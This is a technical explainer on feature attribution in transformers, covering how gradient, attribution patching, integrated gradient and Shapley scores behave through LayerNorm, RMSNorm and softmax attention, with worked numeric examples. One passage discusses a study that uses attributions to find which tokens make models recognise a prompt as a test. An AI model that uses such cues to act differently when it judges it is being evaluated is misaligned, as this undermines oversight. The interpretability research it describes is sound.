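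Suppose x = (3, 4), the block adds (5, 2), and the output is the first entry of h after a final normalisation, without the constant factor √2. Then h = (8, 6) and the output is 0.8. The gradient at h is (0.036, −0.048), so the two entries of h score +0.288 and −0.288, which cancel as they should. The individual scores of the 3 and the 4 depend on the details of the block. Their sum doesn't, because the block sees only the normalised x and so adds the same (5, 2) however long x is. The sum is

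3 × 0.036 − 4 × 0.048 = −0.084

This is neither zero nor 0.8. Doubling x changes h to (11, 10) and lowers the output to 0.74, which confirms that the output is no longer invariant to the scale of x.

The scores of a network's embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start, are therefore certain to cancel only if the first operation on them is a normalisation and nothing bypasses it. They then cancel separately for each token, because each token has its own divisor. Researchers often score a word by adding up the scores of all the entries of its vector. In such a network, this would give every word a score of almost exactly zero, even a word that decides the prediction. The theorem does not apply to other networks, but their scores are not guaranteed to add up to the output.

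Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant during the backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching as doing the same.

### Swapping in an activation from another prompt

Interpretability researchers often compare two prompts instead of comparing one prompt with a baseline of zeros. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example with the language model GPT-2 Small. In the first prompt, John and Mary go to a store and John gives the bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the next word should be "John". In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the second prompt, overwrites one internal activation with its value from the first, and measures how much the difference between the two names' output scores changes. This requires a separate run for every activation.

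Attribution patching estimates the results of all these experiments from one gradient. If a is the activation in the run that receives the swap, a′ is its replacement and M is the quantity of interest, then

estimated change in M = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

with the gradient taken at a. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for every component in the model. For all the attention heads of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates a speed-up of about 30,000 times. If a′ is zero, the estimate is gradient times input with the sign reversed, so attribution patching has the same weakness at a normalisation layer.

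The gradient there is perpendicular to a, so a · ∂M/∂a is zero, and when the swap replaces the whole vector the estimate becomes a′ · ∂M/∂a. This estimate grows in proportion to the length of a′, although that length has no effect on the real output. The table shows the size of this effect in the running example, starting from (3, 4) each time.

| New vector | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
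| (3, 4.1) | −0.0096 | −0.0095 |
| (3, 6) | −0.192 | −0.153 |
| (4, 3) | +0.224 | +0.2 |
| (40, 30) | +2.24 | +0.2 |
| (−3, −4) | 0 | −1.2 |

The estimate is accurate for a small change and acceptable for the swap to (4, 3). Swapping to (40, 30) has the same effect as swapping to (4, 3) because the two vectors point in the same direction, but the estimate is ten times larger and would put the output far above its maximum of 1. Reversing the vector lowers the output by 1.2, which the estimate misses completely.

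In Nanda's experiments, attribution patching was accurate for the outputs of attention heads but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. This is partly because a single head's output is usually short compared with the rest of the stream and, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, likely to be almost perpendicular to it, so swapping it barely changes LayerNorm's divisor. Nanda also blames LayerNorm for the errors in the residual stream near the last layer, where he had expected attribution patching to work almost perfectly because little except the final LayerNorm and a linear step comes afterwards.

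LayerNorm can't be the whole explanation for attribution patching's errors, because Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, found the method no more accurate on a GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm. The method can also be very inaccurate outside the residual stream. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.006 with the measured effects.

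### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, express the error as a Taylor series. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation,

actual change − estimated change = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. It ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. The relevant curvature is that of all the layers after the swap, and they found that it has almost no correlation with the curvature at the swapped component.

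The term ½ δᵀHδ takes only one more backward pass per component to compute, so they propose adding it to the estimate. In the running example, this improves the estimate for the swap to (3, 6) from −0.192 to −0.148, close to the actual change of −0.153. For the swap to (40, 30), it makes the estimate much worse, moving it from +2.24 to −19.4. Zhang and Wang saw a milder overshoot in Pythia-410M, a small language model, on a name task like Nanda's. There, the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and dividing the swap into five steps brought it down to 18%.

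For the reversal to (−3, −4), the correction is zero because the output is constant along the line from (3, 4) towards zero, so all its derivatives in that direction are zero. Zhang and Wang's error bound assumes a smooth function, but the straight path to the reversed vector passes through zero, where the variance is zero and the normalisation layer is not smooth. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the general problem that a gradient at a single point underestimates the effect of a swap where the surface is locally flat.

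Nanda recommends using attribution patching as a first screening, and for that purpose underestimates are more harmful than overestimates. A researcher who checks the top candidates with real activation patching will soon discard an unimportant component that scored high, but will never check an important one that scored near zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two classes of failure that produce such misses. In Zhang and Wang's example from GPT-2 Small, an attention head ranks 7th by its true effect on the name task but 27th by attribution patching.

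### What the gradient gets right

The gradient is still correct. A gradient-times-input score is very nearly 100 times the change in the output when that input increases by 1%. In the example, raising x₁ from 3 to 3.03 increases the output by 0.0038, raising x₂ from 4 to 4.04 reduces it by 0.0038, and doing both leaves it unchanged. The scores predict all three results, including the negative effect of x₂, which affects the output only through the normalisation. They sum to zero because the output doesn't change when every input grows by 1%. However, +0.384 is not the part of the 0.6 that is due to x₁.

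That reading is safe when the function is nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau proved that any method with completeness, linearity and a version of the dummy axiom gives the gradient times the difference between input and baseline, plus a remainder. For inputs between 0 and 1 and methods that meet a continuity condition, they bound the remainder by a multiple of the function's largest curvature. If the curvature is small, all such methods give roughly the gradient times that difference.

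A normalisation layer with a zero baseline is very far from this case. Near zero, the curvature of f reaches about 0.86/e, where e is the stabiliser. For e = 0.00001 that is 86,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Away from zero, the curvature falls as the inverse square of the vector's length, which is why the gradient accurately predicts the effect of a 1% change in x₁ but gives little information about the source of the 0.6.

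## Integrated gradients and Shapley values through a normalisation layer

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value compare the input (3, 4) with a baseline rather than using only the function's behaviour near that input. Since f is 0 at the zero baseline, completeness requires the attributions to x₁ and x₂ to sum to 0.6. Both methods satisfy this, but the shares given by integrated gradients depend mostly on the stabiliser e.

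### A logarithm of the stabiliser

The straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 4) runs through the points (3α, 4α) for α from 0 to 1. These points lie in the same direction from the origin, so the output is 0.6 at nearly all of them. It rises from 0 to 0.6 very close to the origin, where the squared length 25α² is about as small as e. For e = 0.00001, that happens around α = 0.0006.

The sum of the two scores comes entirely from this jump, but the individual scores also build up along the flat part of the line. A step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one, so halving the vector doubles the gradient. At a fraction α of the way along the line, each derivative is 1/α times its value at (3, 4). Multiplying by the input gives gᵢ/α, where gᵢ is the gradient-times-input score, +0.384 for x₁ and −0.384 for x₂. The integral of 1/α from some small α₀ to 1 is ln(1/α₀), which grows without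 limit as α₀ approaches 0. Only the stabiliser stops this growth, by keeping the gradient finite once the vector's length falls to about √e.

The exact calculation takes a few lines and does not come from a published paper. For the second input,

a₂ = −4 · ∫₀¹ 12α² / (e + 25α²)^(3/2) dα

Substituting u = 5α/√e gives

a₂ = −0.384 · ∫ u² / (1 + u²)^(3/2) du, with u from 0 to 5/√e

For small e, this integral is almost exactly ln(10/√e) − 1. The same steps work for the first input, and with r = 5 for the length of the vector, both results have the form

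aᵢ ≈ f · xᵢ²/r² + gᵢ · ln(2r/√e)

The first term divides the output according to each input's share of the squared length, which gives 0.216 to x₁ and 0.384 to x₂. The second term is the gradient-times-input score multiplied by a logarithm. For e = 0.00001 the logarithm is 8.06, and the total scores are +3.31 for x₁ and −2.71 for x₂. For e = 0.000001 it is 9.21, and the total scores are +3.75 and −3.15. Both pairs sum to 0.6, as completeness requires.

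The repair is only partial, because the total is right but most of each score is still the old gradient score magnified about eight times. Dividing e by ten changes the output at (3, 4) only in the seventh decimal place, yet it moves each score by 0.44. This doesn't break implementation invariance, because the two versions of f differ near the origin. But a trained model may never produce a vector that short, so the scores may depend on behaviour that no real input brings out. There is also no standard value of e. *Power law graph attention* (2026), for example, uses 0.000001 in its LayerNorm, a tenth of the value in the first calculation.

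Apollo Research prefer integrated gradients for hidden layers partly because the method behaves well under a change of coordinates. If an analyst rotates the coordinates so that one axis points along the activation vector, that axis receives all the credit. In this example, the direction of (3, 4) gets exactly 0.6, with no logarithm. The logarithm appears when the analyst splits the vector into parts that point in other directions, as attribution to separate components requires.

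One commenter on the post doubts that the derivative at the baseline should matter at all. This objection is hard to dismiss for a normalisation layer with a zero baseline, because when e = 0.00001, almost half of x₁'s attribution of 3.31 comes from the first 1% of the line from the baseline to the input.

### What a program returns

A program approximates the integral with a finite sum, which changes the result again. Suppose the program divides the line into 50 equal steps and takes the gradient at the middle of each. The first midpoint is at α = 0.01, about sixteen times as far out as the jump, so the program misses the jump almost completely. For e = 0.00001, the computed scores are +2.26 and −2.25, which sum to 0.005 instead of 0.6.

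The sum improves slowly with more steps. It is 0.15 with 300 steps, the top of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, and 0.598 with 2,000. A program that takes the gradient at the start of each step has the opposite problem, because its first point is the origin, where the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1/√e, or 316. With 50 steps, this point alone adds 19 to the score of x₁.

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) proved the general version of the first failure in *LibraGrad*. For a zero baseline and any fixed number of steps, excluding the origin, the summed scores through a LayerNorm approach zero as the stabiliser shrinks. They also measured the completeness error of 50-step integrated gradients in seven vision transformers, using 100 images. On average, the sum was off by 6.2 units of the predicted class's output score, compared with 8.3 for gradient times input.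 In one of the models, a large version of CLIP, integrated gradients did much worse than gradient times input, with an error of 8.2 against 1.3.

Mehri and colleagues present the proof as the explanation for these errors, but it may not fully explain them. The proof concerns a single LayerNorm that receives a vector of exact zeros. Vision transformers usually add learned constants to the image data before the first normalisation, so a blank image doesn't reach that layer as a zero vector. The measurements do show that a method can satisfy completeness in theory and still violate it when implemented.

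Users can test for this problem with the "convergence delta" in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*, which compares the sum of the scores with the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. In the 50-step example, the discrepancy is about 0.595, large enough to reveal the problem. With enough steps the check would pass, but the scores would then be +3.31 and −2.71 and would still depend on e.

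Normalising the scores to sum to one can hide the problem and make it worse. *LAYA* (2025), which scores the layers of a network relative to a zero hidden state, normalises the layer scores before comparing methods. In the 50-step example, dividing each score by the sum would give about +450 and −450.

### Removing an input completely

The Shapley value avoids the logarithm because it doesn't use points along the line. With two inputs, it needs only four outputs: 0 with neither input, 1 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone, and 0.6 with both. The output for x₁ alone is 1 because normalisation scales (3, 0) to (1, 0).

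Adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it second raises the output from 0 to 0.6, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.8. Adding x₂ first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers the output from 1 to 0.6, so its Shapley value is −0.2. Leave-one-out uses only the effect of adding each input second, which gives +0.6 and −0.4. These sum to 0.2 instead of 0.6 because leave-one-out counts the joint effect of x₁ and x₂, which is −0.4, twice, while the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

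None of these numbers depends noticeably on e, and each is the result of an experiment that a researcher could run (removing x₂, for example, raises the output by 0.4). This is a clear advantage over integrated gradients from zero.

The difficulty is that the experiments include unusual states. Suppose x₁ is 0.1 instead of 3, while x₂ is still 4. The output is only 0.025, but x₁ alone still produces an output of almost exactly 1, because the normalisation scales a vector of length 0.1 to nearly the same length as it would a vector of length 3. The Shapley scores are +0.51 for x₁ and −0.49 for x₂. Both are about twenty times the output in magnitude because they depend on the state with x₁ alone, whose vector is 40 times shorter than the real one.

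The same effect appears in milder form when there are many components. Suppose 100 component outputs are equally long, perpendicular to one another and equally helpful to the final output. When k of them are present, the output is proportional to √k, because their summed contribution grows with k and normalisation divides it by the vector's length, which grows with √k. The first component added supplies 10% of the final output and the last only 0.5%. The Shapley value assigns 1% to each component. Leave-one-out assigns 0.5% to each, which leaves half of the output unassigned.

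Integrated gradients do well in this example because gradient times input is zero for every component. This makes the logarithm term of the formula zero, so only the first term remains, and each component scores 1%. A zero baseline does most harm to components that differ in how their helpfulness compares with their length, and analysts often want to tell these components apart.

### A baseline of the same length

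Both problems come from vectors much shorter than the input, and both largely disappear if the baseline has the same length as the input. For example, the baseline (4, 3) also has length 5 and gives an output of 0.8. Moving from it to the input (3, 4) lowers the output by 0.2.

The straight line between the two points stays at least 4.95 from the origin, so the stabiliser has no visible effect. Integrated gradients assign −0.101 to x₁ and −0.099 to x₂. The Shapley calculation uses the two mixed states, (3, 3) and (4, 4), which both have an output of 0.707. Either input lowers the output by 0.093 if it changes first and by 0.107 if it changes second, so each has a Shapley value of exactly −0.1.

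The table gives the results for both baselines. They come from applying each method's definition to f, not from a published experiment, and most can be checked with a calculator. For the baseline (4, 3), each entry in the gradient row is the derivative at (3, 4) times the change in that input. The frozen-scale row is calculated the same way, but with the divisor held constant at 5.

| Method | x₁, from (0, 0) | x₂, from (0, 0) | Sum | x₁, from (4, 3) | x₂, from (4, 3) | Sum |
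|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +0.384 | −0.384 | 0 | −0.128 | −0.096 | −0.224 |
| Gradient times input, frozen scale | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, e = 0.00001 | +3.31 | −2.71 | +0.6 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, e = 0.000001 | +3.75 | −3.15 | +0.6 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, e = 0.00001, 50 midpoints | +2.26 | −2.25 | +0.005 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.2 |
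| Shapley value | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.107 | −0.107 | −0.214 |
| Actual change in output | | | +0.6 | | | −0.2 |

With the zero baseline, the scores for x₁ range from +0.384 to +3.75. With the baseline (4, 3), every method that lets the scale change gives each input a score of roughly −0.1. Freezing the scale still gives a different result, because it excludes any effect of x₂ from the start.

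Getting this agreement requires changing the question. The scores on the right explain why the output is 0.6 rather than 0.8. Explaining the 0.6 itself would require a baseline that stands for "nothing", and a vector of length 5 cannot do that because it always has a direction.

The baseline's length affects the scores even when the baseline points in the same direction as the input. Moving from the baseline (0.3, 0.4) to the input (3, 4), which is ten times longer, doesn't change the output. Integrated gradients still give x₁ a score of +0.88 and x₂ a score of −0.88, which are the gradient scores times ln 10, and the Shapley values are +0.46 and −0.46. These scores are defensible because the growth of x₁ alone would have raised the output and the growth of x₂ alone would have lowered it. But anyone who takes an unchanged output to mean that nothing happened will misread them.

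### Choosing a baseline inside a network

Zero remains a common baseline. Captum, a widely used code library, uses zeros by default, according to its *Layer Attribution* documentation. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) measures how features in neighbouring layers influence each other along a line that starts at zero.

In a language model such as LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm and has no bias terms, zero embeddings stay zero through every layer, so a zero baseline is at the jump of every normalisation layer.

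Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, studied the gradient along such a line in LLaMA-3.2. In their example, the model predicts that a person is "liberal", and the plain gradient points to the word "Columbia" earlier in the sentence. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline, with 20 steps, gave disproportionate weight to the first words of the sentence and obscured "Columbia". Their plots showed that the gradient was very large near zero and concentrated on the earliest tokens, so this part of the line dominated the result. On one of their deletion tests, integrated gradients also did worse than gradient times input in both LLaMA models.

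Liu and colleagues blame the unfamiliar inputs near zero and the attention sink, the tendency of language models to direct much of their attention to the first tokens. The attention sink would explain why early tokens stand out. But the large gradients could also come from the first normalisation layer, because the gradient through it grows in proportion to 1/α for any sentence. Their experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the unfamiliar inputs.

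Safety researchers currently use this setting. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) applies integrated gradients to two Phi-3 models, with a zero-embedding baseline and 50 steps, to find which words make a model classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. The paper concludes that the smaller model relies on a few formatting cues.

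A separate experiment gives that conclusion some support. Singh and Chaudhary used the attributions to build a dictionary of words that suggest either a test or real use, then had a language model use it to rewrite 200 prompts. The rewrites changed the smaller model's classification in 59.5% of cases. The percentages of the signal are less reliable than this editing result, because both the total and the individual scores can depend on the step count when the line starts at zero.

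Some models have a better stand-in for a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to fill in masked words, so its mask vector is a familiar input that represents an absent word. According to the paper, ordinary language models, which predict the next word from the previous ones, have no such vector. For them, both zero embeddings and padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs.

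Other papers choose the baseline by the model's output. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers zero, mask, padding and average vectors for the language model RoBERTa, and says the baseline's output should be close to zero so that the attribution scores sum to the prediction itself. *FRInGe* (2026) defines "no information" as the state in which the model's predictions are as uncertain as possible. A zero vector can satisfy both criteria. If a model ends with RMSNorm and a linear layer without biases, a zero vector before the RMSNorm gives every word an output score of 0, and therefore the same probability.

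The average activation is another obvious candidate for the baseline. The length of an average vector is never greater than the average length of the vectors, and it is much smaller if they point in many different directions. The line from the average to a real activation can therefore look like the line from (0.3, 0.4) to (3, 4), and part of each score will reflect the difference in length. *AxBench* (2025) uses the embedding of a single space as the baseline for intermediate representations. This vector occurs in the model, but at the input, and its length may be quite different from that of an activation many layers later.

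An analyst can average the scores instead of the vectors. Expected gradients, one of the methods that *FRInGe* reviews, averages integrated gradients calculated with many real examples as baselines, so every baseline is something the model has processed before. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) similarly replaces missing words with samples from a BERT model (a language model trained to fill in blanks) that was further trained on the datasets in question. The explanations scored significantly better than those that used a BERT model without this extra training.

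For language models, the most practical option is often the activation from a contrasting prompt, such as Nanda's pair about John and Mary. Both endpoints are then real activations, usually of similar length, but the points between them are not. If two vectors of equal length r form an angle θ, the point halfway between them has length r · cos(θ/2). For perpendicular vectors, that is 71% of r, which is long enough for the stabiliser to stay negligible, but for nearly opposite vectors the line passes close to the origin and the logarithmic term reappears. Mixed states for the Shapley value can also have unusual lengths, but these are easy to measure and compare with the lengths that occur on ordinary text. A component with the same output in both prompts scores zero, however much it contributes to each.

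### One module at a time

Researchers can also avoid the origin by applying attribution to a smaller part of the network. The earlier block adds (5, 2) to a residual stream of (3, 4), which raises the output from 0.6 to 0.8. An analyst can divide this rise of 0.2 between the two entries of the block's output by using a baseline that sets only those entries to zero and leaves the rest of the stream in place. The line then runs from (3, 4) to (8, 6), far from the origin. Integrated gradients give about +0.34 to the 5 and −0.14 to the 2, and e has no noticeable effect. A zero baseline for one block is much safer than a zero baseline for the whole stream, but the scores cover only what that block changed.

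*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) follows the stream through the layers in order. It applies the final normalisation and the last step of the model to the vector after each chosen layer to get the probability of the predicted token. The path starts at an average hidden vector, visits the chosen layers and ends at the last one. Each layer receives the change in probability since the previous stop, and these changes sum exactly to the total change. Nguyen's default program doesn't use gradients, so it can't miss a jump, and the sum is as exact with 4 steps as with 64.

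In the running example, a path that adds x₁ first and x₂ second would give +1 and −0.4, the result for one of the two orders that the Shapley value averages. *IG-Lens* avoids the question of how to split credit between components by fixing the order, which is reasonable because layers act in a fixed order. The result still depends on which layers are chosen as stops. When Nguyen asked Llama-3.2-1B for the capital of Vietnam, layer 12 received 0.96 for the word "capital" in the answer, but it was the lowest layer selected, so its score included the credit for all the layers below it. Nguyen also warns that the method leaves out what a layer contributes through the layers above it.

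*LIG* (Layer-wise Integrated Gradients; Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) divides each layer of BERT into two modules. The first maps the token vectors to the outputs of the attention heads. The second maps those outputs to the token vectors of the next layer and contains both of the layer's LayerNorms. Integrated gradients require a single number, but each module returns a vector, so *LIG* attributes the distance between the module's output and its output at the baseline. It rescales the scores in each module to sum to one. To find how much token i contributes to token j, it multiplies i's share in each head by that head's share in the second module and sums the products over all heads.

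They then calculated the same contributions for the whole layer at once and compared the two results on 1,700 sentences, with 32 steps per integral. This comparison tests consistency (whether the parts agree with the whole), not faithfulness (whether either agrees with what the model does when a token is removed). Suzuki and colleagues caution that the distances are comparable only among tests that use the same baseline for the whole layer.

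In the second module, the choice of baseline hardly mattered. Whether the head outputs were set to zero or to their values at the first module's baseline changed the distance by at most about 0.001. This may be because Suzuki and colleagues hold the residual stream fixed while they vary the head outputs, so the input of the first LayerNorm starts from the token's own vector rather than from zero, as in the example with (3, 4) and (8, 6).

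The baseline for the attention module mattered more. Suzuki and colleagues got the best results by replacing every token in the sentence with a copy of token j, the one whose next vector they wanted to explain. When the whole layer used this baseline too, the distance between the two sets of shares was 0.214. All tokens then carry the same value vector, so the attention output is that vector however the head distributes its weights. But token j is the same in the baseline and the input, so its own score is always zero. They estimated that score in two ways, from a zero baseline and from the attention weights, but they have no proof that either estimate is right.

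## Attention weights that must sum to one

An attention head may attend to several tokens that carry nearly the same information, such as two mentions of the same name. Attention can then move from one mention to the other without changing the output, and an analyst who tests the mentions one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

This happens because of the softmax denominator. The weight of position j is

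sⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

where zⱼ is the position's attention score, the scaled product of a query and a key (not an attribution). All positions share the denominator, so raising one attention score shrinks the weights of all the others. RMSNorm ignores a doubling of all its inputs. Softmax instead ignores the addition of the same number to every attention score, because this multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

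### The derivative of one attention score

Let f be the output that the analyst wants to explain, and let gⱼ = ∂f/∂sⱼ be its sensitivity to the weight sⱼ, as if the weights could change independently. They can't, and a small increase in zⱼ changes all of them:

∂sⱼ/∂zⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

∂sₖ/∂zⱼ = −sₖsⱼ for every other position k

Multiplying each change by its sensitivity and adding up gives

∂f/∂zⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ sₖsⱼgₖ

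Because the weights sum to one, 1 − sⱼ is the sum of all the other weights. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, use this to rewrite the derivative as

∂f/∂zⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

The sum equals gⱼ − ḡ, where ḡ is the weighted average of all the sensitivities, so the derivative can also be written as sⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ). An attention score therefore gets credit only if its position is more useful than the average position the head attends to.

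If the denominator were frozen, the derivative would be sⱼgⱼ. Letting it vary subtracts sⱼḡ, an amount proportional to the position's share of the attention. In a normalisation layer, the amount subtracted for each component is similarly proportional to its share of the squared length. Here too, the subtracted amounts cancel the total, so the derivatives for all positions sum to zero.

The chain rule passes these derivatives on to the queries and keys. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses them in this way to attribute outputs through both routes, and *Echo* (2026) gives the exact matrix form for the query. In the notation used here, the derivative with respect to the query is

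(1/√d) · Σⱼ sⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ) kⱼ

The value vectors don't pass through the softmax, so a head's output is linear in them when the attention weights are held fixed. The problems below therefore affect the credit assigned for where a head attends, but not for what it copies.

### Two positions with the same information

Edin and colleagues illustrate the problem with three positions, here called A, B and C. Their weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If f is this output, each position's sensitivity equals its value, and the weighted average ḡ is 1. The derivative is 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0 for A and B, and 0 for C because its weight is 0.

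To remove an attention score, set it to minus infinity, so that the position gets no weight and the others share what it had. If A goes, B takes all the weight and the output is still 1. If B goes, A takes over. If both go, the weight moves to C and the output falls to 0. (C's weight must start slightly above zero for this to work. Attention scores of 10, 10 and 0, for example, give C a weight of about 0.00002.)

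The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which A and B can be added. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half. Integrated gradients also give each one half if A and B start from attention scores far below C's. With a baseline of three zeros, however, A, B and C get equal attention, so A and B are still present and the output is already 2/3. That leaves only 1/6 for each of A and B.

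| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out, frozen denominator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Restoring one score after removing both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, A and B rising from −10 to 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from three zeros | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The frozen denominator gives a sensible split in this example, but after one removal the remaining weights sum to only 0.5, whereas attention weights always sum to one.

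The fourth row is the reverse of leave-one-out. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes circuits in terms of logic gates. In those terms, A and B form an OR gate, because either one is enough to produce the output. According to the paper, methods based on removal can't recover a complete OR gate, while methods based on restoring can. Restoring fails on AND gates, where one part is useless without the other.

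The scores can mislead even when A and B don't carry identical information. Suppose B's value is 0.8 instead of 1. The output is 0.9, and the derivatives are +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B. B gets a negative score, even though it carries most of the information needed for the output, because shifting attention from B to A would raise the output slightly. Removing B raises the output from 0.9 to 1, so leave-one-out also scores B as harmful. Removing both still reduces the output to 0.

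Edin and colleagues call the effect attention self-repair and prove a general bound. Choose a small threshold ε and call a position significant if its weight exceeds ε. If all significant positions have the same sensitivity g, then for each of them

|∂f/∂zⱼ| ≤ ε · sⱼ · Σ |gⱼ − gₖ|

where the sum runs over the positions that are not significant. The smaller the threshold at which the condition holds, the closer the derivative is to zero. The condition is weaker than identical value vectors, since two vectors may differ in ways that the rest of the network ignores.

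### How common it is in language models

Edin and colleagues searched for real sets of attention weights that nearly meet the condition of their proof. They ranked a model's attention weights by sⱼgⱼ and kept every set with at least one weight in the top 1%. Of these, they kept the sets with two or more weights above 0.01. They then divided the standard deviation of the sensitivities at those positions by their mean, and counted the set as self-repair if the result was below 0.1.

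Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input, depending on the model and the dataset. These counts come from a large total, because a model computes a separate set of weights for every head at every token, so a text of a few hundred tokens produces many thousands of sets. The counts also depend on the thresholds, which Edin and colleagues say they chose only to get a manageable number of cases to plot. When they loosened the limit from 0.1 to 0.2, they found more cases, but the added ones showed less self-repair.

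The selection uses only weights and gradients, so it doesn't show whether removal behaves as predicted. To test this, Edin and colleagues removed the two largest attention scores in each selected set, first separately and then together. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, on a task of checking claims against documents, removing both consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the two single effects. They found the same pattern in other models and when they removed three scores. This is better evidence than the counts because it measures the model's output.

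### A softer softmax in the backward pass

Their correction changes only the backward pass. The model runs as usual, but the program then recomputes the weights at a higher temperature T before it calculates the softmax derivatives:

s′ⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₘ exp(zₘ/T)

A temperature above 1 evens out the weights, so positions that had almost no weight get a little more. Their sensitivities usually differ from those of the positions with the most weight, so the differences gⱼ − gₖ no longer cancel. Edin and colleagues use T = 2 and call the result temperature-adjusted softmax gradients.

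With attention scores of 10, 10 and 0 for A, B and C, the ordinary derivative for A is about 0.00001. At T = 2, C's weight rises from 0.00002 to 0.003, and the derivative rises to 0.0017 (leaving out a constant factor of 1/T). This is about 150 times larger, but still far smaller than the change of 1 in the output when A and B are removed together. The correction therefore helps A and B rank above irrelevant positions, but it does not recover their Shapley values of one half.

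Edin and colleagues say that they developed the method empirically. In their plots, it matches the effect of joint removal better than the ordinary gradient does. They chose a temperature of T = 2 using one model and two datasets. They later found that the best temperature varies and that very high temperatures make the attributions worse.

The softmax correction is one of three parts of GIM, a method that also freezes the normalisation layers and halves the gradient at products. It seems to be the least important of the three. On the question-answering dataset BoolQ, Edin and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the output fell, as a fraction of its original value. Leaving out the softmax correction changed this fraction by at most 0.06 in each of five models, and improved the result in two. Leaving out the frozen normalisation lowered the fraction by more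 than 0.2 in four of the five.

### When zero is the right answer

A score of zero for A correctly predicts the effect of removing only A's attention score. Edin and colleagues accept this, and write that the choice between single and joint effects "depends on the causal question being asked". They argue that the joint effect is the right target if a change would affect several interacting attention scores, and that the single effect is the right target otherwise.

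Suppose an earlier component marks both mentions of a name as relevant, which gives A and B their high attention scores. Removing that component lowers both scores, and the output falls to 0. Leave-one-out on the earlier component therefore gives the right answer, even though leave-one-out on the attention scores gives zero for each. The gradient misses the effect at both levels, because the earlier component's gradient is the sum of the contributions through A and B, which are both close to zero.

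Changing a single key, by contrast, alters only one attention score at each later token, so B really would compensate. A correction that always targets the joint effect would overstate the importance of A's key. Edin and colleagues admit they "naively assumed" that every change affects all the interacting attention scores. Checking this assumption in a deep network is hard because the number of paths from an early component to later attention scores grows exponentially with depth.

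In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair after replacing a whole head's output. They take the change in the output score and subtract the change in that head's own direct contribution. The difference comes from later components that adjust. Attention self-repair, by contrast, takes place inside a single softmax and needs no later component.

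Redundancy between heads can be large. In the name task on GPT-2 Small, three heads help to write the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single removals. The paper also proves that no method that uses only a head's activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone can always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant head.

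In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) address this by holding a sample of later heads at their original values when they replace the outputs of earlier ones, so that the later heads can't compensate. With the ordinary measure, the primary heads in the name task score 0.14 and the backup heads 0.74. With the later heads held fixed, the primary heads score 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60. Freezing the denominator has the same purpose in the three-position example, where it stops B from taking over A's weight. Both interventions measure what a part contributed in the original run, whereas ordinary removal measures how well the model performs without it.

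### When one weight is close to one

A gradient can also be close to zero when no position is redundant. Suppose a head attends to only two positions, with attention scores of 8 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. The weights are 0.9997 and 0.0003, so the output is almost 1. If s is the larger weight, the derivative of the output with respect to the larger score is s(1 − s) = 0.0003, but removing that position lowers the output to 0. Leave-one-out detects this effect because no other position carries the same information.

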